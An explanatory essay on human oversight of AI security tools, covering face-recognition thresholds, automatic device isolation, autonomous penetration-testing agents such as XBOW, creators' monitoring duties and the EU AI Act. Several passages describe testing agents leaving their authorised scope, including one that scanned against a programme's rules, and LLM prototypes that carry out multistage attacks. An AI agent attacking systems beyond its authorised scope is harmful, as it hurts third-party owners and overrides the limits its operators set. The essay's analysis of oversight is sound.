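# Human oversight of AI security tools and the duty of their creators to monitor use

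## What are AI security tools, and where does a person stand in their decisions?

An AI security tool uses machine learning to detect, identify, test or act against threats to computers, places or people. Defensive software monitors an organisation's computers and accounts for signs of an intrusion, and can cut off the ones an attacker has taken over. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and choosing its own next action. Testing agents attack a system with its owner's permission, to find weak points before someone hostile does. Identification tools mostly serve physical security. Face recognition compares a photograph with a store of known faces, plate readers check passing cars against a list of wanted ones, and weapon detectors search camera or scanner images for a gun or a knife.

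A tool's creator is the company or group that develops or sells it, and its operator is the organisation that uses it, such as a police force or a company's security team. EU law calls them the provider and the deployer. The affected people, such as a man whose face resembles a suspect's or a nurse whose computer loses its network connection during a shift, usually had no say in the purchase.

### From input to action

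Most of these tools work the same way. A model turns an input, such as a photograph or a record of network activity, into a score, and the software compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose in advance. A score above the threshold produces an alert, and either a person or the software then acts on the alert.

People take part in nearly every step of a police face search in Britain. The Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and forces run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, typically from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. An algorithm from the company Cognitec scores its similarity to the stored faces and returns a list of candidates that score above a set threshold. A trained member of staff compares the faces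 by eye and passes any confirmed match to the investigating officer, who looks again and must find other evidence before acting. Both checks depend on the reviewers resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Whoever sets the threshold is not one of these reviewers, but determines how many candidates they see.

Defensive software can detect an attack and respond to it before anyone looks. Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption feature combines signals from devices, email and user accounts into a single incident and, when confidence is high enough, isolates a device or suspends an account. Microsoft describes a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where a user had opened a malicious file. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software selected isolation at 09:25:02, and by 09:25:28 the computer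 was off the network, 128 seconds after the first alert, with no action by an analyst. This is a vendor's account of a success it chose to publicise. People are involved before and after the decision. The operator's staff can exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses beforehand and undo any automatic action afterwards, and Microsoft's experts review what the feature has been doing.

With a testing agent the order changes, because the agent has to act to get its inputs. A person supplies a target, perhaps a web address and a login, and a scope, meaning the systems, data and people the agent may touch and the actions it may take. The agent then sends requests, reads the replies, picks its next step and tries to break in. Scoring comes late, when a check determines whether a suspected flaw is solid enough to report. A person therefore reviews the report only after the agent has been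 inside the target. That review protects the report's readers from false alarms, but the server's protection depends on the scope and on whoever is watching the run.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A tool can raise a false alert, meaning a wrong match or alarm, or it can miss a real threat. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the Cognitec algorithm. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a reference set of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. The true positive identification rate is the share of the first group of searches that returned the right person. The false positive identification rate is the share of the second group that returned anyone.

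| Face-match threshold | Right person returned, per 1,000 searches for enrolled people | Somebody returned anyway, per 1,000 searches for people not enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more people in every thousand searches for someone in the database. The police also receive about 300 more lists containing only strangers in every thousand searches for someone who is not in it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many searches are for people in the database and how much harm a wrong lead does. The test photographs were fairly good, and the laboratory warns that poorer operational images may need a different threshold.

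Error rates differ by race and sex. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women who were not in the reference set returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women. At 0.90, there were no false matches for any group, but the algorithm found 87% of the Black subjects who were in the reference set and 98% of the Asian subjects.

British police have already fought over this setting. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches giving a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. On the laboratory's figures, even the strictest setting keeps more than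 nine in ten true matches, so either most of the lost leads were false or real police images score far worse than the test images did. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is now in force, but the Home Office says the operational setting returns the true match in over 99% of searches, which on the laboratory's table would put the threshold at about 0.80 or lower.

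Creators of defensive software tend to quote precision, the share of the software's detections that were real attacks. Microsoft's stated confidence level of 99% or higher for containment refers to precision. A precision of 99% still allows one mistaken detection in a hundred, and precision does not measure how many attacks the software missed.

### What a mistake does to bystanders

Collateral harm is harm to people or systems that were not the proper target of a security measure. With identification tools, the harm people fear is wrongful arrest, but a false match can also cause lesser harms. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that a facial recognition camera in London wrongly matched him and police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved his identity. They did not arrest him. Wilding and Boffey write that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests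 from searches of the national database, though the number of people questioned after a false match is unknown.

Security software can harm the organisation it protects. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that mistook a core Windows file for a virus. *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (The Register, 2010) reports that the software quarantined the file, which made computers restart repeatedly. The update also disabled their network access, which made them harder to repair. CBS News reported that about a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injury, and that some postponed elective surgery. The episode predates the current generation of AI products, but they can fail in the same way when they act automatically on a wrong classification before a person has checked it.

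For a testing agent, collateral harm means entering a server whose owner never agreed to the test. A company's web pages routinely link to machines that other firms run, so an agent that follows those links can leave the test's scope without changing its behaviour.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person can be in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each action before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the tool act by itself and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody reviews the action or can stop it. The QNET isolation counts as on the loop because staff could release the computer, but only 26 seconds passed between the software's decision and the finished isolation.

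A menu setting often determines which decisions need a person's approval. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, in a copy from 2024, lists full automation, several levels of "semi" automation that hold some or all file removals for approval, and no automated response. Customers who joined from 16 August 2020 get full automation by default. Microsoft recommends it to everyone, saying that customers who use it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed. Many earlier customers had approval as their default, with requests that expire after seven days and then count as refusals. Microsoft's newer instructions note that the "semi" level still allows automatic attack disruption to act without manual approval, so an operator who chose that level to keep a person in the loop has one for file removals but not for isolating devices.

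Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that many disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether people mean in or on the loop, and that the answer should vary by action, not by product. His criteria are how bad a mistake would be, how easily someone can reverse it, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can shape the inputs. Reversibility matters most. Software may sort and rank alerts with nobody in the loop, since sorting changes nothing in the system. It may block a network address under supervision if the block expires by itself. Attacking a live production system needs explicit approval for each target, while attacking an isolated copy needs only supervision. Ghanem does not want approval required everywhere, partly because of approval fatigue, in which people scrutinise actions less when they must approve many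 mostly harmless ones. He points to a 2025 contest, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, that banned human interaction. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about. His scheme is a proposal, and he presents its central claims as untested hypotheses.

### Automation, autonomy and the case of XBOW

An automated tool follows steps fixed in advance, while an autonomous one chooses its steps, including in situations its designers did not foresee. For example, an old-fashioned vulnerability scanner crawls a website and flags whatever matches its list of known signatures, whereas an agent decides which part of the site looks promising and writes an attack for it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) turns this distinction into a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. The right-hand column below matches the paper's descriptions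 to the three positions of the human.

| Level | Name | What the tool does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | Nothing | Does all the work |
| 1 | Manual tools | Runs the commands it receives | Makes every decision |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | Suggests plans and code, using a large language model | Carries out every action |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Runs whole attack sequences in well-defined settings | On the loop; handles odd cases and checks results |
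| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Plans, scans, attacks and suggests fixes with little help | On the loop |
| 5 | Autonomous | Does every task in all conditions | Out of the loop |

The scale measures how much of the work a tool can do, not who can stop it. An operator could run a Level 4 tool and still approve each step. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches judged that no Level 5 system existed and that the leading products were at Levels 3 and 4.

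His main example is XBOW, an AI penetration tester, which carries out authorised attacks to find security flaws. In the summer of 2025 it reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems, often for a reward. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the product as fully autonomous and claims that it "requires no human input", but it also describes a good deal of work done by people. Staff helped to sort the companies' written rules on what testers may touch, because software could not always parse them, engineers built a scoring system to pick the most promising targets, and the security team reviewed every finding before submission. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* that somebody has to decide what to point the system at, and that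 after that it runs alone.

Mayoral-Vilches has a stake in this argument because his company, Alias Robotics, develops CAI, a rival tool that he places at Level 4 as a work in progress. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) lists XBOW among the closed-source alternatives to CAI. However, the facts he relies on come from XBOW's own post, so a reader can check them. His inference from them is weaker where he takes the review before submission as proof that the AI needed a human safeguard, because XBOW's stated reason for the review was to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

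The review does seem to have had errors to catch. De Moor put the false-positive rate at between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. Of nearly 1,060 reports, XBOW counts 208 as duplicates, 209 as merely informative and 36 as not applicable (its own team withdrew most of these 36). These figures are hard to reconcile with the post's claim that the companies confirmed every submission as a real security issue. XBOW also filtered findings through "validators", automatic checks that, for instance, open the page in a browser to see whether the planted code runs. Some validators used a language model, but NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW crediting the product's success to the validators that checked the AI's findings with fixed, non-AI code.

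None of this checking covered whether the testing itself was within a programme's rules. One company removed XBOW from its programme because the rules did not allow automatic scanners. Reviewing the findings could not have prevented that mistake, since the scanning came first. In *XBOW on HackerOne* (August 2025), Waisman announced that the firm would concentrate on testing customers' software before release, where a stray request is less likely to reach a live service.

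Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, called XBOW's workflow "autonomous within the scope you set for it", which is probably the fairest description. Mayoral-Vilches wants a stricter usage that excludes a product from Level 5 if there is any point where a human can veto. He worries that buyers who take "autonomous" literally will withdraw their staff from the places where the tool still needs them. He gives no example of a buyer who has done so.

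## Why are operators and creators each said to owe oversight?

Mayoral-Vilches's worry about buyers who withdraw their staff assumes that someone should be there. That assumption rests on two separate claims, that operators must have a person decide how to act on a tool's output and that creators must keep monitoring the tool after selling it. People often defend the two together, but most arguments for one give little support to the other.

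### Arguments for a human decision by the operator

The most familiar argument is that a person should decide how to respond to an alert because the right response often depends on facts that the tool never receives but a person working for the operator can find out. A face-matching algorithm, for example, has no information about whether the man it matched was in prison on the night of the burglary. According to the International Bar Association's *The evolution of surveillance technology*, software usually makes a "first pass" over the data and a person decides how to act on it. Mayoral-Vilches made a similar case for security testing in 2025. He thought AI lacked the context and intuition often needed to judge how serious a flaw is or to reproduce an attack with many steps, though claims of that kind date quickly.

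The argument's weak premise is that the person overseeing the tool has information the tool lacks. An analyst who sees only the alert and the score has no such information, so the argument supports oversight only by someone with separate information and time to use it. It is also weaker whenever an operator can give the tool the missing facts, for example by listing the machines it must never disconnect.

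One legal argument is that intrusive measures must be both necessary and proportionate, and that someone with legal authority must decide whether they are, because a similarity score measures neither. A measure is necessary if no milder one would have worked, and proportionate if its benefit justifies the intrusion. The argument seems right, but it doesn't require a new human judgement every time. A legislature or a senior officer can apply both tests in advance to a whole class of cases, and probably should where the cases are much alike, as with blocking a network address that is sending out malware. Cases of stopping people in the street are less alike, because a watchlist may include a missing child as well as a wanted robber, and the same alert calls for different conduct in each case.

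Where nobody can undo an action, the next argument runs, a mistake costs far more than a pause, so a person should approve the action first. Whether that follows depends on the numbers. Suppose that a proportion p of proposed actions are wrong, that each wrong action does harm H, and that a reviewer catches a share d of them. Each review costs c, counting staff time, delay and the correct actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake. Prior approval is worth having when

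p × d × H > c

If a tool is wrong once in a hundred times, each mistake does £10,000 of harm (H), and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes (d), then review prevents £50 of harm per action on average. That is worthwhile if a check costs £5, but not if the delay typically lets an attacker do £500 of damage. Irreversible harm makes H large, which is why Ghanem gives reversibility so much weight. But a poor reviewer makes d small, and waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A hospital may never recover files that an attacker encrypts during a ten-minute wait. The formula also puts a price on every harm, which many people would refuse to do for a wrongful arrest.

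The affected person's claim to be heard depends less on the tool's accuracy. It rests on the premises that anyone facing a serious measure deserves a chance to dispute the grounds for it, and that only someone who can understand an unexpected answer and change the outcome can offer that chance. The operator must therefore supply such a person. The hearing need not come before the measure. Warning the holder of a suspicious account before suspending it would tip off a thief, so a quick hearing afterwards may have to do.

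On this view, oversight also requires more than a human presence. When the London camera wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, police officers were standing in front of him, and by his account he still spent 30 minutes proving who he was. Computer Weekly's *Developers have a moral duty to create ethical AI* cites a University of Essex project's July 2019 review of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition trials. The reviewers found a "presumption to intervene" among officers, who tended to trust the system's matches even when the matches were wrong.

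Finally, a person must answer for the result. Someone harmed by a wrong decision can reasonably ask for an explanation, a remedy and perhaps a sanction, and software cannot make amends or be punished. This argument requires a named person to be responsible, but it does not require a reviewer at each step, since a chief constable can answer for a policy without reviewing a single match. The danger is that an organisation can meet this requirement by naming somebody who had no real control.

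### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. He reasoned that a machine that keeps learning in use follows rules its maker did not write and its operator cannot foresee, so neither can fairly be blamed. In his view, society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody answers. Robert Sparrow reached a harsher conclusion about weapons that pick their own targets. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be blamed for a war crime, and rejected all three. He concluded that using a weapon is wrong if nobody can justly answer for what it does.

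How much of this applies to AI security tools depends on what has to be predictable. An operator can know, from tests such as the National Physical Laboratory's, roughly how often a face search will return a stranger at a given threshold, though not which stranger. Whoever picks the threshold chooses to run that risk and can be held responsible for it. An agent is closer to Matthias's case because it chooses its own steps. Even so, a company that gives an agent open access to the internet can foresee that it might leave its scope, even if the company can't predict which server it will enter. Dog owners are in much the same position. The responsibility gap therefore looks narrower than Matthias feared, but it remains because some harm will come from behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed. Where different firms supply the model, the product and the service, each may also have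 seen only part of the problem.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite failure, in which somebody is blamed too easily. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system by absorbing the blame. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose instruments gave conflicting readings. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them in that position.

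A police reviewer can be blamed in the same way. Her list of candidates depends on a threshold someone else chose, a photograph someone else took and an algorithm she cannot inspect. If she passes a wrong match, her name is on the record. This does not excuse an officer who skips the required search for other evidence, because he controlled that step. Elish's concept helps diagnose particular cases but does not measure how common they are. It suggests testing any oversight arrangement by asking whether the people who will take the blame could have prevented the harm. The answer often depends partly on whoever built the tool.

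### Why creators are said to owe more than a sound product

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) already places some of this burden on creators in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of nonbinding recommendations. One of its principles, as the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) lists them, is that both creators and operators shall provide evidence of a system's effectiveness and fitness. According to Packt Hub, creators should also specify what an operator needs to know, and tell affected people what the operator does and how an operator's error could affect them. Tech Monitor reports that the guide recommends that the parties agree on responsibility and liability, where possible, before development and deployment. Such an agreement would settle in advance who fills Matthias's responsibility gap.

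The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals, is more explicit about what should happen after release. Its Code of Ethics (2018) says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, people should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Tricia Griffin's doctoral thesis gives a general reason for such codes. As Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* summarises it, society should treat AI developers as professionals who make moral decisions through the software they write.

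The case for a creator's duty usually begins with what the creator knows. The creator has tested the tool and the operator usually cannot see inside it, so the creator must tell the operator where it fails. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that creators foresee harm. It compared AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies had already filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies had named the relevant type of harm beforehand in 58% of incidents where they had provided the AI system, 38% where they had both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they had only deployed it. But many of the warnings were vague. In a sample of 94 matches between incidents and warnings, 43 rested on general remarks such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed".

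What a creator knows about a tool when selling it supports a duty to inform customers once. A continuing duty depends on that knowledge going out of date, which happens when customers' photographs get worse or the creator updates the model. The creator is also not always the best source of information about the tool. For example, the National Physical Laboratory produced the published measurements of bias in Cognitec's algorithm.

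The creator's power over the tool is a better basis for a continuing duty. Normally only the creator can correct a fault for every customer at once or withdraw the product, and it must keep monitoring for problems because it cannot correct faults it does not know about. Allmendinger and colleagues give two examples of creators using this power. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Both companies acted under outside pressure. The extent of the duty depends on how the creator distributes the tool. A company that runs face searches on its own servers can cut off a customer immediately, but a programmer who has published attack code cannot withdraw it.

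The argument from profit is about fairness. A creator earns money from an activity that exposes third parties to risks they never agreed to, so the creator should bear some of the cost of controlling those risks. By itself, this supports buying insurance as much as monitoring, and it does not apply to anyone who gives a dangerous tool away. It does give a reason not to leave control of the risks to commercial interest. Allmendinger and colleagues found 383 incidents of AI failures and limitations whose type a company had disclosed in its filings, and in 245 of them the relevant warnings named only the company as the party that would suffer. The pattern is unsurprising because companies write these filings for investors, but it suggests that harm to outsiders may get little attention until it costs the company money.

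Tony Porter argues that creators can foresee misuse. Porter, a retired senior police officer, was appointed surveillance camera commissioner by the British government in 2014 and later became chief privacy officer of Corsight AI, a face recognition supplier. Price, who interviewed him for IFSEC Global, describes him as a key contributor to the Bridges case, in which the Court of Appeal overturned a ruling in favour of police use of live face recognition. In a white paper for Corsight responding to the EU's proposed AI law, Porter wrote that developers have "a moral and ethical duty" to ensure that their products serve only as a force for good. He accepted that even a flawless design can end up with an "oppressive end user". He therefore argued that suppliers should find out what each client wants the tool for, check that the purpose is legitimate, and refuse to trade with customers who do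 not uphold internationally recognised human rights.

His reasoning is essentially that a supplier can foresee that some customers will abuse the tool and can reduce the abuse at a reasonable cost, and that anyone in that position has a duty to try. Nobody can *ensure* good use, so the duty has to mean taking reasonable steps. A check at the point of sale would miss a customer who later changes, such as a police force under a new government. Porter told Computer Weekly that where organisations have used face recognition unlawfully, the cause was how they deployed it, not the technology. If so, a supplier who takes the duty seriously has to know something about how its customers deploy the tool.

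General figures show that people often misuse AI, but they are little help to a company judging which police force might abuse a plate reader. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all reported incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents in that category, 329 are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

### How researchers defend building attack tools

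People who write offensive software have the hardest time denying that they could foresee harm, because the software is made to break into computers. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) analysed 16 papers describing 15 prototypes that use large language models to attack systems. The papers mentioned ethics for 13 of the prototypes, but only one paper mentioned an ethics board. The most common motive given was that penetration tests are valuable but expensive, and many papers added another justification or described a precaution.

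| Justification or precaution | Number, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Defenders need to prepare for AI-guided attackers | 9 |
| The prototype is not yet good enough for real use | 3 |
| Attackers already use language models | 2 |
| The work continues earlier papers or security tools | 2 |
| Defenders and decision-makers need transparency | 2 |
| The paper gives details of its sealed-off test environment | 8 |
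| The paper or tool suggests ways to detect or fix the attacks | 3 |
| Somebody should monitor what the model is doing | 3 |

Most of the justifications are for building or publishing a tool, and few of the precautions concern what happens after release. All the prototypes ran in sealed-off test environments, whether or not the papers gave details, but Happe and Cito point out that such environments typically protect the researchers' own computers and not other people's. They also found two claims in one paper that fit badly together. According to its results section, the system completed multistage attacks in five of ten test environments and partly succeeded in nine, but according to its ethics section, a limited set of attack capabilities kept the possible harm down.

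The two earliest papers kept a person in the loop or discussed doing so. Later papers, written to measure what the models could achieve alone, did not mention it. Happe and Cito assume that anyone who uses such a tool in practice will restore human oversight, but they offer no evidence for this, and XBOW, according to its founder, runs on its own once somebody has chosen the target.

Happe and Cito favour open publication, and ten of the 15 prototypes came with code or other materials. They endorse the argument that criminals can get equivalent tools on the black market, so restrictions mostly hurt people who obey the law. They think more autonomous tools need precautions such as a human in the loop, not secrecy. They wrote three of the papers in their own sample, so they are partly defending their own practice. The black-market argument is strong against rules that inconvenience only honest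 users. It is weaker where the published tool is cheaper or easier to use than the criminal one, and it does not remove a creator's duty to monitor the copies it still controls. Selective supply is also an established practice. Companies that sell software for controlling machines during undercover attack exercises, such as the makers of Cobalt Strike, often run background checks on buyers.

### Objections to the creator's duty

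A critic can accept that misuse is foreseeable and still hold that the user's free choice breaks the chain of responsibility. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), showed that this idea runs deep in legal thinking. When somebody deliberately exploits an opportunity that another person provided, people normally trace the harm to the deliberate act and no further. By this reasoning, a locksmith who sells picks is not responsible for a burglary committed with them. The critic can add that a police force has its own lawyers, disciplinary rules and inspectors, so blaming its supplier treats trained professionals as if they could not help themselves, and may even give them an excuse.

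Defenders of the duty can reply that two parties may be responsible for different things, the officer for the unlawful search and the supplier for continuing to serve a customer whose purposes it knew or had good reason to suspect. The comparison with the locksmith fails for a hosted tool, because a locksmith's involvement ends with the sale, while a company that hosts a face search runs every search on its own computers. Creators also influence the customer's choice, as Microsoft does by making full automation the default. The objection still mostly holds for someone who published a general-purpose tool and has had nothing to do with it since.

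Others would say that creators are the wrong people to monitor use. A creator, perhaps in another country, sees a search request without the case file and cannot tell whether the target is a kidnapper or a journalist's source. If it blocks a search for a kidnapper, an unelected private company has overruled a public authority, and the victim has nowhere to appeal. Creators would also have a commercial incentive to be strict with small customers and lenient with large ones.

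This is right about individual cases, and a sensible version of the duty leaves them to the operator. Creators can still judge error rates, breaches of scope and the use of functions the contract forbids. When something looks wrong, they can question the customer or go to a regulator that has a public mandate. Porter himself wants a dedicated regulator for biometrics with a clear legal framework. On legitimacy, declining to supply a service is not the same as governing, though some government customers dispute a supplier's freedom to set limits. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights also call on companies to respect human rights whether or not the state does.

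The hardest objection to answer is that monitoring customers is itself surveillance. To notice abuse of a face search tool, its creator would have to see the photographs being searched, which show suspects, witnesses and bystanders. The creator of a testing agent would likewise have to see weaknesses that its customers have not yet repaired. The people in the photographs never agreed to let a second organisation see them, and thieves would have good reason to target the collected records.

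Creators can often tell how a tool is performing from the number of searches, the threshold setting, the software version and customers' reports of false alerts, without learning whom anybody searched for. An operator can keep the detailed records and open them to an independent inspector after a complaint. These measures are good at finding malfunctions but poor at finding deliberate misuse, because ten searches for a minister's critics look the same in a count as ten searches for burglars. To detect such misuse, a creator has to see the content of the searches, and that monitoring must then meet the same tests of necessity and proportionality as the searches themselves.

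### What incident records show about human involvement

It would help to know whether tools do less harm with a person in the loop. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and analysed in detail the 1,901 that involved a company with suitable SEC filings before and after the incident. A language model labelled the incidents, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against a human coder's. The labelling instructions sort incidents by who stood between the system's act and the people it harmed. The categories are out of, on and in the loop, plus "human support" for acts that a person carried out using the system as a tool.

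The paper reports where the harm arose, but it does not report how many incidents fall at each level, so it gives no split by human involvement. Apart from seven incidents that the researchers set aside, 1,107 arose in the system's own output or behaviour, 472 in people's interaction with it, and 315 in wider systems such as labour markets. The 1,107 can include incidents that involved a human. For example, if an algorithm returns the wrong face and an officer approves the match and makes an arrest, the harm can still count as arising in the system's output.

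A published split would also need careful reading, because the coding rules count an incident as in the loop only if a person approved or carried out that particular decision before it took effect. The category therefore includes the mistakes that reviewers let through but leaves out most of the wrong matches they rejected, since those rarely became incidents.

The larger problem is that nobody can convert incident counts into rates without knowing how often people used each kind of tool. For example, a database might list 80 incidents from tools with a person in the loop and 20 from tools without one. If the first group made 80 million decisions and the second made 2 million, the rates are 1 and 10 per million, so the tools with a person in the loop have four times as many incidents but one-tenth the risk per decision. If the usage totals were swapped, the conclusion would reverse. Such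 a comparison needs a usage figure for every tool and oversight arrangement, like the Home Office's 25,000 face searches a month. Even accurate rates could mislead if operators reserve human review for their most dangerous decisions, because those decisions would do more harm whatever the reviewers achieved.

The incident counts are uncertain as well. The databases rely heavily on media coverage, and MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample behind its tracker. Selecting incidents for analysis changes the mix further. Misuse by malicious actors makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected but only 8% of the 1,901 they analysed. Searches also miss incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) identified 695 incidents in two databases, then examined a random 280 of the 2,775 records its search had passed over and found 23 more that qualified.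 At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) addresses human involvement more directly, because it separates cases in which an agent acted from those in which a person acted on its output. But it counts each campaign as one record, however many people were affected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cautions that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and that analysts have to identify the technical, organisational and contextual causes of incidents. For a wrongful arrest, that would mean recording what the reviewer saw, how long she had to decide and whether she could have stopped the arrest.

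## What do laws and official guidance require?

European law will soon require creators and operators to keep some of the records that incident researchers lack. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Almost none of its duties on human oversight and monitoring apply to security tools outside that class, so a creator first needs to work out whether its tool is high-risk.

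### Which security tools are high-risk in the EU

Face recognition is the clearest case, because Annex III of the Act includes remote biometric identification in its list of sensitive uses of AI. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. That covers a shop camera used to spot known thieves and a police search on a CCTV still, but not an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with her own passport. Annex III doesn't mention plate readers or weapon detectors, so most of them are outside the class unless they also do something on the list, such as profiling people for the police.

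Software that only protects computers also mostly falls outside the high-risk category. The nearest entry in Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water supplies and digital networks. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* gives examples of these components, including systems that monitor water pressure, but excludes anything "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A recital explains a law and is not binding by itself, but the European Commission follows this one in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the draft as clearly distinguishing safety components from cybersecurity components.

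A cybersecurity tool can still be high-risk if it is part of a regulated product. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI safety component in one of these products is high-risk if the product law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that the Commission's draft lists cybersecurity AI as potentially high-risk on this basis. An intrusion detector built into an insulin pump might therefore be high-risk even if the software that protects the hospital's whole network is not.

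The Act's oversight rules probably do not apply to Microsoft's automatic isolation feature or XBOW's testing agent, even though both act before anyone reviews the action. There is a case for this gap, since cutting off a laptop is usually less serious than detaining a person, and requiring human involvement could slow down a defence that has to be fast. But the faulty McAfee update of 2010 led hospitals to turn patients away, and it came from a product whose only purpose was cybersecurity. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does cover security software, but it mainly concerns flaws that attackers could exploit, not a working product that disconnects the wrong machine.

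The AI Act also excludes systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the exclusion applies whatever type of body does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a police force that buys the same face search tool as an intelligence service must still follow the Act. Cases are harder when a government describes ordinary policing or border surveillance as national security, because that description may decide whether the Act applies.

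Another exclusion covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Most of the prototype attack tools that Happe and Cito reviewed would probably qualify until somebody put them to practical use.

### What operators must do

The Act's main rule on human oversight mostly concerns design. *Article 14*, which the European Commission's page gives as it stood in July 2026, requires creators to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The operator's staff must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it, and stop the system safely. The creator can build safeguards into the tool, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or do both.

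Nobody has settled what "effectively" means. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging when oversight is effective, when an overseer recognises automation bias, or when she understands a system well enough. An inspector can easily check a stop button, but finding out whether a reviewer still questions the system's matches after 200 correct ones would need a different kind of test, such as slipping known false matches into the reviewer's work. The Act does not explicitly require such a test.

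Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, so a person on the loop may be enough. It does not generally require a human in the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, where an operator may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of the two may be the person who operates the system. According to the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, this enhanced oversight is required because a wrong match has serious consequences.

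The second check is valuable because it is done "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches. If their errors are independent, a quarter of the false matches get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and simply agrees, half get past, and the second check catches nothing. Even reviewers who never speak to each other may make the same mistake, because both see the same blurred photograph and the same resemblance between two men.

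The requirement also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself, because the exception depends on the law. But the condition is loose enough that a member state could drop the second check for whole categories of police work, though the rest of Article 14 would still apply. Shops and stadiums cannot use the exception, so their guards could face a stricter rule when deciding whether to eject a customer than police do when deciding whether to detain someone.

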